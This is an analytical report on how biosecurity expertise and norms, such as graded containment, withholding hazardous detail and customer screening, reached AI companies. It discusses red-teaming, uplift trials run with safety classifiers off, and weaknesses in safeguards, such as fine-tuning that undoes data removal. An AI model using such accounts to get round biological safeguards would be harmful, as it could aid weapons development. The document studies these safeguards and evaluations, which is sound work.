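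Another 2025 vacancy, Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)*, was open to a wider range of backgrounds. Applicants needed an advanced degree in biology or substantial research experience. The company was interested in biosecurity researchers and in people who had built AI tools for science or run large testing projects.

By 2026 Anthropic was recruiting a manager for its biological safety researchers, at $405,000 to $485,000 a year. The job posting, *Research Manager, Biological Safety*, listed Python, modern biology and familiarity with biosecurity frameworks among the minimum qualifications. It gave as examples the Biological Weapons Convention, the federal rules on handling dangerous pathogens, and the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons.

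OpenAI and Google DeepMind looked for people with similar backgrounds. OpenAI required at least eight years of technical CBRN experience for its *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*. It suggested seven years of experience, or equivalent depth, in biosecurity, biodefense, public health or a related field for its *Product Policy Biosecurity Policy Manager*. Google DeepMind looked for experience with dual-use research and biological weapons frameworks for its *Principal Virologist, Responsible Development and Innovation*.

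A different DeepMind advertisement suggests that the labor market had changed by 2026. Google DeepMind's *Senior Virologist, DeepMind* required two years' experience applying biosecurity principles to questions where microbiology and AI safety meet. Someone with that experience has probably already worked for an AI company, a contractor or a nonprofit that tests models. Such a hire might bring DeepMind another AI company's methods, which would look like a biosecurity norm from outside the industry.

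The national security policy lead for biotechnology is more of a government-relations job. Anthropic's *National Security Policy Lead, Biotech* (2026), posted on July 20, required a top-secret clearance held currently or within the past two years. Anthropic preferred applicants with ten years in biotechnology or biosecurity policy and experience at the NSC, the Pentagon or the health department. The clearance requirement almost guarantees a candidate from government or a government contractor. But the duties begin with American competitiveness in biotechnology, and the policy lead would represent Anthropic to officials while other teams built the safeguards.

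A job advertisement is good evidence of what a company wanted on a particular date, but it can't show whether the company filled the job, who got it or what that person did. In March 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* reported on a policy manager job covering chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, and noted a similar job at OpenAI. Capacity traced the details to a job description on LinkedIn. Neither report named anyone, so despite Semafor's headline, they are evidence only of a vacancy.

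Advertisements also make jobs sound grander than they are. Anthropic told prospective CBRN scientists that their work would "directly prevent the development and proliferation of biological and chemical weapons", though no classifier can do that alone.

These vacancies are mostly evidence of selection, meaning that companies sought people for ideas they already wanted. Anthropic's *Biological Safety Research Scientist* describes a job translating "complex biosecurity concepts into concrete technical safeguards". That work is close to carrying an idea, but Anthropic had already decided it wanted those concepts. A new hire might still contribute a particular test or limit that nobody there had thought of. The advertisement's writer may also have been an earlier recruit from biosecurity who had persuaded colleagues that such knowledge mattered. The vacancies date from 2025 and 2026, so they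 are weak evidence of how the idea got in around 2023.

### Who can hold up a release

The same advertisements give some idea of how much authority the specialists were meant to have:

| Job | Tests and limits | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, red-team biosecurity scientist | Designs tests and helps establish "thresholds of concern" | No stated role |
| Anthropic, biological and chemical scientist | Builds tests and classifiers | Contributes to risk assessments that inform decisions |
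| Anthropic, biological safety manager | Answers for the quality of tests and decides when a safeguard is ready | Makes recommendations to leadership |
| OpenAI, biosecurity policy manager | Helps decide which biological assistance to allow or restrict | Evaluates launches and gives guidance |
| OpenAI, biosafety red-teaming specialist | Shapes test questions and criteria for success | Recommends next steps |

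All five help with tests or limits, but none has a stated power to stop a model. The red-teaming specialist leads a final review, but it covers only which outside researchers deserve a reward for finding flaws in OpenAI's biological safeguards. The Anthropic manager can decide that a classifier isn't ready, but refers the larger decision to leadership. If leadership always follows a manager's recommendations, the manager has a veto in practice, but a job description can't show how often leadership follows them.

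In one known case, Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days because of a biological test, according to a TIME investigation summarized in Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room*. In February 2025, five members of the company's red team learned at a conference that a controlled trial suggested the unreleased model could help terrorists make biological weapons. They spent hours on the results in a hotel room without settling whether the model was safe.

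The eventual findings were mixed. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reported that the model had given novices some help, but that even the best plan by someone using it contained mistakes that would make it fail. Outside experts disagreed about how much the model had improved. The episode shows that the red team's results could delay a release, but not that Graham or anyone on the team could have ordered the delay, or extended it past ten days if management had wanted to launch.

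In a later trial, biodefense experts graded weapons-acquisition plans by people who had up to two days to write them. Those with access to Claude Opus 4 did much better than those with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) says the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training acquire such weapons, so it released Opus 4 with stricter protections as a precaution. The experts supplied evidence for that decision, but the company had set the policy that linked such evidence to protections. The company also acknowledged internal debate about the size of the risk.

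Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026) that the company would not launch a model that reached a critical capability level without suitable safeguards. King said in July 2026 that no model had reached that level, so DeepMind had not yet had to withhold a model to keep this promise.

Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards aren't enough and that AI biosecurity needs clear triggers for action before a crisis. Agreeing on a trigger in advance would strengthen the specialists' position considerably, because they would only have to show that a model had crossed a threshold, rather than persuade executives days before a launch that the threshold was right.

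Without such rules, employees who disagree with management depend on its goodwill. *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired the three in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust", after they had accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. The story doesn't identify them as biosecurity specialists, and the firing doesn't settle who was right, but a virologist at OpenAI who was thinking of objecting to a launch would have noticed it.

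### The credibility objection

A skeptic could say that the companies hire these experts mainly to look responsible, and there is some evidence for this. In OpenAI's words, its biosecurity policy manager is supposed to help the company "engage credibly" with biosecurity experts and public health institutions. Graham's CV mentions frequent briefings for governments and the media, including a feature on 60 Minutes. According to the full headline of Fortune's *Anthropic red team pushes AI models into the danger zone* (2025), the team also burnishes Anthropic's reputation for safety.

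The objection is strongest for advisers and trustees, whose names are public and whose effect on biological safeguards is hard to find. It is weaker for the people who build the tests. A company that wanted only a respected name would not require Python skills or pay a manager more than $400,000 to reduce a classifier's false alarms. The tests also led to the ten-day delay, which the company might have preferred to avoid, but the delay is weaker evidence than it looks because it became a dramatic story in TIME about how seriously Anthropic takes safety. Stricter protections are better evidence because they cost money to run and annoy legitimate scientists when they block harmless questions.

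Even if the skeptic is right about why a company hired someone, that person may still have changed the company. Suppose a company recruits a well-known biosecurity expert for their reputation alone, and the expert then persuades it to adopt a limit on its models that it had not planned. This would be stronger evidence than usual that the expert carried the idea into the company, because the company can't have hired them for the limit.

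## Which biosecurity practices AI companies adopted, and who brought them

Job histories and advertisements can show that a company wanted biosecurity expertise. Tracing a practice back to whoever introduced it is a better test of whether people brought it with them. Five practices from biology have counterparts in AI: graded containment, withholding hazardous detail, review of dual-use research before it starts, customer screening, and threat assessment by people who know how hard laboratory work is.

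Concern about biological risk is too widespread among AI companies to trace to a few people. According to Anthropic, every safety framework that leading AI developers had published by July 2025 mentioned it. The specific rules vary more between companies, so they are easier to trace.

### Graded containment

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes work at one of four biosafety levels, each with its own working practices, safety equipment and building requirements. *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI* explains that the American manual matches containment to risk. The risk depends on how infectious the microbe is, how severe a disease it causes, how easily it spreads, where it came from and what the scientists plan to do with it.

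Biosafety level 1 is for microbes that don't make healthy adults ill. *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP* gives HIV as an example for level 2 and the SARS viruses for level 3, which covers potentially lethal diseases that people can inhale. Level 4 is for similar diseases with no vaccine or treatment.

Anthropic introduced its AI safety levels (ASLs) in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023. Anthropic (2023) described them as "modeled loosely" on biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models like Claude 2, which sometimes gave information about biological weapons that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to be of much use. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines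 and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

Each level had two sets of precautions. Deployment measures addressed the dangers of people using a model, and containment measures addressed the dangers of merely possessing one. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to reach a level whose containment measures weren't ready.

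A biologist would recognize this structure, but biosafety levels exist mostly to prevent accidents, while ASL-3 containment was mostly meant to stop someone from stealing the model. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, classifies preventing theft as biosecurity and preventing accidents as biosafety, although controlling who has access helps with both.

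#### Who wrote the policy

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the levels were his idea. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, from November 2023, he said he spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months, writing several drafts from scratch "in addition to devising and proposing the ASL system". He said one of his co-founders spent half their time on it over the same period. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that "the analogy was to bio-safety levels", according to The Singju Post's transcript, *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

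Amodei says he borrowed the analogy behind Anthropic's safety levels from biosafety. He had trained in biophysics before he worked on AI, and had probably seen biosafety signs in biology buildings. But he had not made a career in biosecurity and was already running Anthropic, so a career move did not bring the levels to the company.

He had some reason to emphasize his own part, because he was arguing that executives should be deeply involved in writing such policies. Chief executives also tend to get credit for their staff's ideas. But Anthropic had a reason to credit the levels to a biosecurity specialist, since that would have made it look more expert, and the people it thanked came from AI safety. It wrote the policy in the spirit of a framework that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was developing with ARC Evals, a group that tested whether models could act autonomously. Anthropic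 called the group's expertise in assessing AI risk "instrumental".

Biosecurity specialists had a narrower role. Anthropic said it would consult "world-class biosecurity experts" on which biological threats and capabilities to test for. It also developed its security measures with researchers who were then writing a RAND report on protecting model weights. None of these advisers had to join the company to help. Matheny was an Anthropic trustee that September, so he may have had a chance to comment on the policy, but that is not evidence that he shaped it.

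#### What became of the levels

In October 2024 Anthropic redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards only, having previously also used the term for models. This brought the term closer to a biosafety level, which describes a laboratory and its precautions. In March 2025, however, the company moved away from the biological model by dropping its promise to define each level's tests in advance, saying that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

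A complete rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy followed on February 24, 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Anthropic now uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs) only to describe the protections on existing models. For future models, it found lists of required controls "overly rigid" and prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about the risk.

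The company also stopped promising to keep its own models' risk acceptable regardless of what its competitors did. It separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, reasoning that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development. In biosafety, by contrast, a university can't relax its level-3 precautions because another laboratory has relaxed its own.

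Version 3.4 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- *Non-novel weapons.* The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic's planned response is to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including classifiers, access controls for trusted users and rewards for people who find flaws.
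- *Novel weapons.* The model can substitute for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon, one that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic suggests that such specialists number in the hundreds. It plans to apply the same protections to a wider range of uses and to tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon.

Anthropic reworded the second threshold in May 2026 and judged in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that the tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

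These thresholds still draw partly on biosecurity. They distinguish attackers by their skills and resources, as threat assessments do, and they treat known weapons differently from new ones. Sandbrink had drawn a similar distinction in 2023, but so had others, and it is too general to trace to any one author.

#### Is the analogy any good?

The people who wrote the biosafety levels could list known pathogens at each one. Vaniver points out that the higher AI levels had to be speculative, and Anthropic acknowledged this in its original policy, comparing the work to "building the airplane while flying it". The AI scale also had no top level, unlike the biosafety scale, which stops at 4. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) warns that this could create a false sense of safety by implying that safeguards can always keep up with models' capabilities.

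In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, David Manheim argues that a pathogen attacks bodies, which change little and which medicine increasingly understands, while an AI system could attack computers, infrastructure, institutions and people's beliefs. Biology has mandatory reporting and agencies to receive the reports, and Manheim saw nothing comparable in AI. Laboratory scientists also have a personal reason to follow the rules, since they could be the first to get infected, whereas a programmer who skips a safety test on a model doesn't face that danger.

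One reply to Manheim was that the quality of an analogy depends on which similarity an argument uses. That seems right, and it partly supports the AI safety levels. They need only the principle that precautions should increase with danger, which doesn't require AI to spread like a virus. Anthropic's later difficulties came from trying to specify precautions for dangers that nobody had seen yet, where the biological model helped least.

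A commenter on Vaniver's post who had worked in level-3 laboratories thought the metaphor was fine, but objected that the commitments were voluntary and might let policymakers look as if they had acted.

Later events gave that objection some support. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biological classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The company disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report and downgraded its own February verdict. Public disclosure counts in its favor, but a laboratory that left a containment system off for 11 months would also have to answer to an outside body.

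### Withholding hazardous detail

Biologists sometimes leave dangerous methods out of their publications. In 2011, a US advisory board asked two journals to withhold details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board reversed itself the next year and both papers came out in full, so even biologists did not agree on the norm.

AI developers had withheld work over fears of misuse before they hired many biosecurity specialists. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2, mainly because people might use it to produce deceptive text. Someone who moved to AI from biosecurity could still have extended the practice to biological risks.

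The developers of Evo, a model that generates DNA sequences, removed harmful viral data before training it. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that users can undo this by training the model further on the missing data. Evo and its successor were still among the few biological design tools with any such safeguard. A journal that cuts a method from a paper faces a similar problem, since a competent reader may work out the method anyway.

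Classifiers on general models are another way to withhold dangerous information. They let a company sell a model that contains dangerous knowledge while blocking the answers that would reveal it. A language model can also undo other people's withholding by reconstructing what editors cut. Gryphon included this misuse in the list it drew up for Anthropic, which is good evidence that specialists from outside the company brought the norm of withholding to its attention.

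Anthropic also redacts its public risk reports. Under version 3.4, it must disclose in general terms that it has made redactions, give at least 200 employees the full text, and ensure that every part is seen by at least one outside reviewer. Its examples of redacted material are training methods and the names of organizations it works with. Any company would want to keep those private, so the practice can't be credited to biosecurity.

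The closest parallel to the biological norm is a laboratory trial that AI companies helped to fund. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results after a board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security had considered the risks of publishing them and authorized publication.

### Review before the work starts

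In the life sciences, reviewers can assess a risky experiment at the proposal stage. They ask whether it is worth doing, whether a safer experiment would answer the same question and what precautions it needs. For biological research that uses AI, this kind of review is still a recommendation. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls for independent and institutional review before a project begins and again as it proceeds.

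Anthropic's 2023 policy included a partial counterpart. Before each training run, staff would forecast the model's abilities and its chance of reaching the next safety level. They would then test it at every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in technique. The tests were meant to trigger a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase below the danger line. A model that narrowly missed triggering the warning at one test would still be below that line at the next, because its effective compute would have grown only fourfold.

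Keeping to the scheme was harder. Anthropic (2026) records that one round of tests was three days late in the first year, and that the tests in one area were never designed to provide the sixfold margin. In October 2024 the company moved regular testing from every three months to every six and dropped the fixed margin, because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to support it. By August 2026 it also reviewed models before deploying them to its own staff, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

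Biology committees that review dual-use research can decide that an experiment shouldn't happen, but Anthropic's staff assumed that the company would build the model and used these checks to determine when the safeguards had to be ready.

Anthropic most likely got the idea of tying safeguards to capability tests from Christiano and ARC Evals, whom it credited. Alstott's Senate testimony, which called for independent review before training, came too late to be the source because he gave it on the day Anthropic's policy took effect. RAND could have passed on the same idea earlier, when Anthropic consulted RAND authors about security, but there is no evidence that it did.

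### Screening customers

DNA suppliers check both the customer and the sequence ordered, and the sequence check has traditionally relied on lists. CSIS counts 63 agents and toxins on the main federal list, and about 150 items once export controls are included. An AI tool could in principle design a dangerous organism that is on neither list, which makes the customer check more important.

AI companies have close equivalents of both checks. A classifier examines the request, and a verification program examines the person or organization making it. Anthropic planned for the second check in 2023, using the example of a model with potentially harmful biological abilities that were also useful for cancer research. A small group of vetted researchers might have access to such a model if their organizations had strong security.

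A year later Anthropic described an "enhanced due diligence" process in which it would consider how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial its work would be. In November 2026 the company released one model in two forms, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone could use Fable, which had strong biological safeguards. Organizations doing biomedical research could apply for Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

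In theory, the better a company can check its customers, the less it has to restrict everyone else. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that Anthropic had also relaxed its general restrictions, cutting biology blocks on the model by about 85% while still barring dual-use work in subjects such as virology and toxicology.

Professional credentials aren't enough to show that a customer is safe. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Checking only their scientific credentials might well have let them through.

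No draft or witness connects the verification program to Matheny, Alstott or the biologists Anthropic hired to work on its safeguards, though Matheny and Alstott both wanted safeguards on gene synthesis. The program resembles DNA screening, but that is weak evidence that it came from biosecurity, because so many industries check their customers. The phrase "enhanced due diligence" in Anthropic's 2024 plan is no evidence of this either. It is a standard term in banks' rules against money laundering, where it means closer checks on high-risk customers. Whoever wrote the plan may have had banks in mind, or may simply have used a phrase that had become common in business.

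### Judging threats by laboratory skill

People who study biological weapons have long argued about *tacit knowledge*, meaning skills that are hard to put into words and unwritten know-how. A biologist may learn from a colleague how healthy cells look under a microscope, or which step in a protocol always takes longer than stated. If making weapons depends heavily on such knowledge, a chatbot trained on every published paper may not help a beginner much.

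Past cases support both sides. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had millions of dollars and some trained scientists in the 1990s, but failed to make biological weapons. But in 2017, two Canadian scientists recreated the extinct horsepox virus for about $100,000, ordering much of the DNA by mail. CSIS uses both cases to argue that less expertise and money are needed than before, although the Canadians were experienced virologists with plenty of tacit knowledge.

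The first AI counterpart was red-teaming by specialists. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for world-class experts in the particular threat to red-team an ASL-3 model for at least many dozens of hours on each subject before the company deployed it. Anthropic also raised the possibility of uplift trials using people with roughly the skills of real attackers. Gryphon was already doing such work for AI developers. Of the five practices, red-teaming has the best-documented link to people from biosecurity, though Casagrande and his colleagues did this work under contract.

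Of the people who moved between these institutions, Sandbrink has the closest connection. Hong and colleagues cite him for the concern that language models could help novices acquire dangerous skills. They also cite a 2024 paper he co-wrote when noting how little research had tested whether good scores lead to success in a laboratory. Sandbrink had also advised Google DeepMind, but the company could have found his publications without him.

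Early evidence on whether AI increases biological risk was thin. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that both the theories of how it might do so and the attempts to measure the effect were uncertain, and called for more rigor. A virology test and a laboratory trial later addressed different parts of that problem.

#### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test with researchers from MIT, the Center for AI Safety and a Brazilian university. It has 279 questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures, where tacit knowledge should matter. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, in keeping with the norm of withholding detail.

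Human experts scored only 21.1% on text-only questions in their own specialties, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). CSIS reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the expert virologists in April 2025. Claude models went from below the expert average to comfortably above it within a year. By November 2026 beating the experts was no longer remarkable, and Beam's developers compared their model with other AI models instead. They placed it among the highest scorers on the text-only questions. They also used a newer test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons.

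The virologists got almost four-fifths of the text questions wrong, so outscoring them is less alarming than it sounds. A good score shows that a model can recognize the likely cause of a problem when an expert has described it in technical terms. A beginner might not notice the problem, or might describe it too vaguely for the model to help.

#### A trial with 153 novices

Anthropic tried to measure laboratory skill directly in 2024, in a pilot with eight people. Those who used Claude did no better than those with only the internet, but both groups did surprisingly well on the basic tasks. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people thought, and helped sponsor a larger trial.

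Hong and colleagues ran that trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June 26 and August 22, 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models were the latest from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off, so the trial measured how useful the models were without those safeguards rather than how useful the public versions were.

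Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a biosafety level 2 laboratory. They got safety training but no protocols or help from staff, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks used a harmless stand-in to model the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome was completion of the three middle tasks. The researchers registered the trial in advance, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

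| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close (P = 0.059). The group with models succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average. It also had more people reach 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the last four tasks. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI help, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a slight disadvantage) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit).

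The models were worst at helping with DNA assembly, where they often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if the hard part is seeing how to do something. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped.

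The trial's biggest weakness is that so few people completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to do so. At the completion rates they got, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that AI had no effect. The researchers also made the work easier than a real project by supplying the laboratory and materials and separating the tasks. They warn against treating the result as a worst case, because the models dated from mid-2025 and novices may become better at using them. By late 2026, improvements in both the models and novices' ability to use them were well under way.

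#### A product of both fields

This trial took its question and expertise from biosecurity, and some of its people and the comparison with and without a model from AI safety. Luca Righetti, one of its two senior authors, works at METR, formerly ARC Evals. Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, funded the trial. Each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design.

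Biosecurity specialists in turn learned something about tacit knowledge from a trial that existed because of AI. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were harder than the experts and pilot tests had suggested. The trial showed that the barrier differs a great deal from task to task, though one trial can't settle the old argument about tacit knowledge.

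The uplift trial therefore fits poorly with the hypothesis that people who changed jobs brought biosecurity norms into AI. Randomized trials come from medicine, and neither biosecurity nor AI seems to have had this kind of experiment on its own. It seems more likely that the two fields developed it together, mostly through contracts, grants and shared authorship.

### What stayed behind in biology

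Two of biology's strongest controls have no real counterpart at American AI companies. The first is licensing. It is a crime for a US laboratory to possess the most dangerous pathogens without first registering with the federal government. No federal law requires a company to get a license before training or keeping a dangerous model. California has a much weaker requirement. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) notes that the state's SB-53 requires developers to disclose their safety practices.

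Licensing needs an outside authority, so companies couldn't have adopted it by themselves, however persuasive their biosecurity staff were. Anthropic now says the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably to have third parties decide whether each developer's safety argument is adequate. Company policies have at least affected the law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such policies as a foundation for SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

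The second missing control is the institutional review committee. American universities that do federally funded genetic engineering have biosafety committees, which must include at least two members from outside the institution and can refuse to approve an experiment. Anthropic could set up something similar without waiting for a law. Since April 2026, its trustees have been able to request outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers, but the reviewers only assess the company's reasoning and cannot stop a training run. China's 2025 rules go further on paper because they include institutional review specifically for AI.

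The trial by Hong and colleagues went before an ethics committee, whose usual job is to protect research participants. The advisory board was responsible for reviewing whether the knowledge itself might be dangerous.

The table sets out the evidence for each practice. Contractors are not movers, so they appear only where they are the better explanation.

| Practice | First AI use | Linked mover | Evidence that a mover carried it |
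|---|---|---|---|
| Graded containment | Anthropic's AI safety levels, September 2023 | None. Amodei says he proposed them | Very weak. His account points to borrowing by analogy |
| Withholding hazardous detail | GPT-2, 2019, for misuse in general. Biological versions came later | None. Gryphon's experts raised the biological version with Anthropic | Weak for a mover, good for contractors |
| Review before the work starts | Anthropic's forecasts and tests during training, September 2023 | None. Anthropic credits Christiano and ARC Evals | Very weak. The likeliest source is AI safety |
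| Customer screening | Anthropic's plan for vetted access, September 2023 | None | Weak. Banking is an equally plausible model |
| Threat assessment that stresses laboratory skill | Gryphon's work for AI developers, 2023 | Sandbrink, through advice to DeepMind and publications | Suggestive for Sandbrink, good for Gryphon as a contractor |

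## National laboratories: expertise lent instead of hired

Gryphon's biologists influenced OpenAI and Anthropic without joining either company. Scientists at the national laboratories have worked with AI companies in a similar way, mostly under agreements between institutions. An institution *lends* expertise when its employees work on another organization's models or tests while keeping their jobs, often without leaving their own buildings. An IPA assignment is a halfway case, because the assignee keeps the old job but works in the host's office. A lent expert hasn't made a crossover, so the strict definition of carrying doesn't apply, but the host may still do something it would not have done otherwise.

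### Why the knowledge stays put

A security clearance lets people see the classified information their job requires, but not take it to another job. A weapons designer who left Los Alamos for an AI company would still have a duty of secrecy, and couldn't explain a classified nuclear danger to colleagues without clearances or describe it on an ordinary company computer. The company would gain the designer's general judgment but couldn't lawfully use much of what the designer knew.

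AI companies can employ people with security clearances. OpenAI promised that researchers with clearances would advise on AI safety in the laboratories' nuclear security work. Those researchers must still handle classified material at an approved site and leave it there, which limits what the company gains from their clearances.

The tests can also be sensitive. Anyone testing whether a model would help a bomb-maker has to know which answers are dangerous and correct, and a bomb-maker could learn what to ask from a list of good test questions.

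Secrecy matters less in biology, where scientists publish most of what they know. The laboratories can lend other things in this field, including equipment, safety staff and committees that review experiments on people.

### Los Alamos and OpenAI

OpenAI (2024) announced its partnership with Los Alamos on July 10, 2024. Tejal Patwardhan led the work at OpenAI and Nick Generous at the laboratory, according to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024). OpenAI wanted a real laboratory because its earlier trial with Gryphon had used only written tasks.

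The announcement also noted that Biden's executive order had directed the Energy Department's laboratories to help evaluate advanced models, including their biological capabilities. Los Alamos already had a new AI Risks Technical Assessment Group to lead its part of the work. Both institutions therefore had reasons to cooperate that didn't depend on Patwardhan or Generous, and the laboratory's interest in AI risk probably came more from the president's order than from OpenAI.

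OpenAI planned to test experts and novices using GPT-4o with video and voice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), published 17 months later, reports a version with only novices, who typed questions into an older kind of chatbot interface running OpenAI's o1. Early volunteers had found the video and audio distracting, and the model kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

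Ten Los Alamos employees without laboratory experience took part. The researchers randomly assigned five to use o1 and the internet, and the other five to use the internet without AI. Each participant had to put a ready-made loop of DNA into *E. coli*, grow the bacteria and get them to make proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. This took about three days, and anyone who failed could try again. The researchers then checked for proinsulin by mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass.

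| Outcome | o1 and the internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Made detectable proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The first row is weak evidence that o1 helped, because even if it made no difference, at least three of the four first-attempt successes would fall in the AI group about 26% of the time. The groups differed by one person on the most important outcome, whether the bacteria had made the protein. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, and found that people without AI could mostly manage the task, so AI had little room to improve on their results.

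Romero-Severson and colleagues say the study was too small for statistical significance. They also argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for it, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather record in detail how people use the AI and where they go wrong. That is reasonable for a small pilot, but not enough for a company that has to decide whether a model is safe to release. By their own rule of thumb, the AI group would need at least 100 people to represent a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure.

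The larger trial by Hong and colleagues took the approach the Los Alamos researchers reject, although it also recorded how far novices got through the tasks, which those researchers would count as a main result. Both studies split the work into parts so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory sessions four months before the Los Alamos paper came out, so they can't have taken this idea from the paper, though they may have heard about the pilot earlier.

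#### Who controlled the study

The laboratory led the study. It employed all four authors, paid for the project from its internal research fund and approved it through its review board. OpenAI provided access to its models, and the paper thanks Patwardhan and Miles Wang, also of OpenAI, for technical help. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) describes much the same division of work and credits the laboratory's scientists with the experimental design. OpenAI had less control over this study than over the one it ran with Gryphon, which had several OpenAI staff among its authors.

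Drawing on the pilot, Los Alamos suggested to OpenAI that a model could refuse to give specific instructions for operating laboratory equipment, since novices struggled there and an attacker might too. The paper also recommends formal review of experiments on people, even when the law doesn't require it, so the laboratory was offering one of its norms along with its test. The paper doesn't report that OpenAI adopted either suggestion.

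By the time the study came out in December 2025, OpenAI had released several models stronger than o1. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that such trials are too slow to repeat for every release. They propose that a consortium run a few large ones, find out exactly where AI helps, and turn those points into quick tests for later models. OpenAI described the Los Alamos work as a successful earlier collaboration when it announced a broader partnership with the laboratories, focused mainly on using its models for science and nuclear security.

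### Anthropic and the nuclear weapons agency

Anthropic has said that a private company would struggle to evaluate nuclear risks alone because the information is so sensitive. It went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons. Anthropic has given both February and April 2024 as the start of the partnership. One date may refer to the agreement and the other to the first tests.

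Staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Because the model ran in a secure government system, the testers could use what they knew without revealing it to the company.

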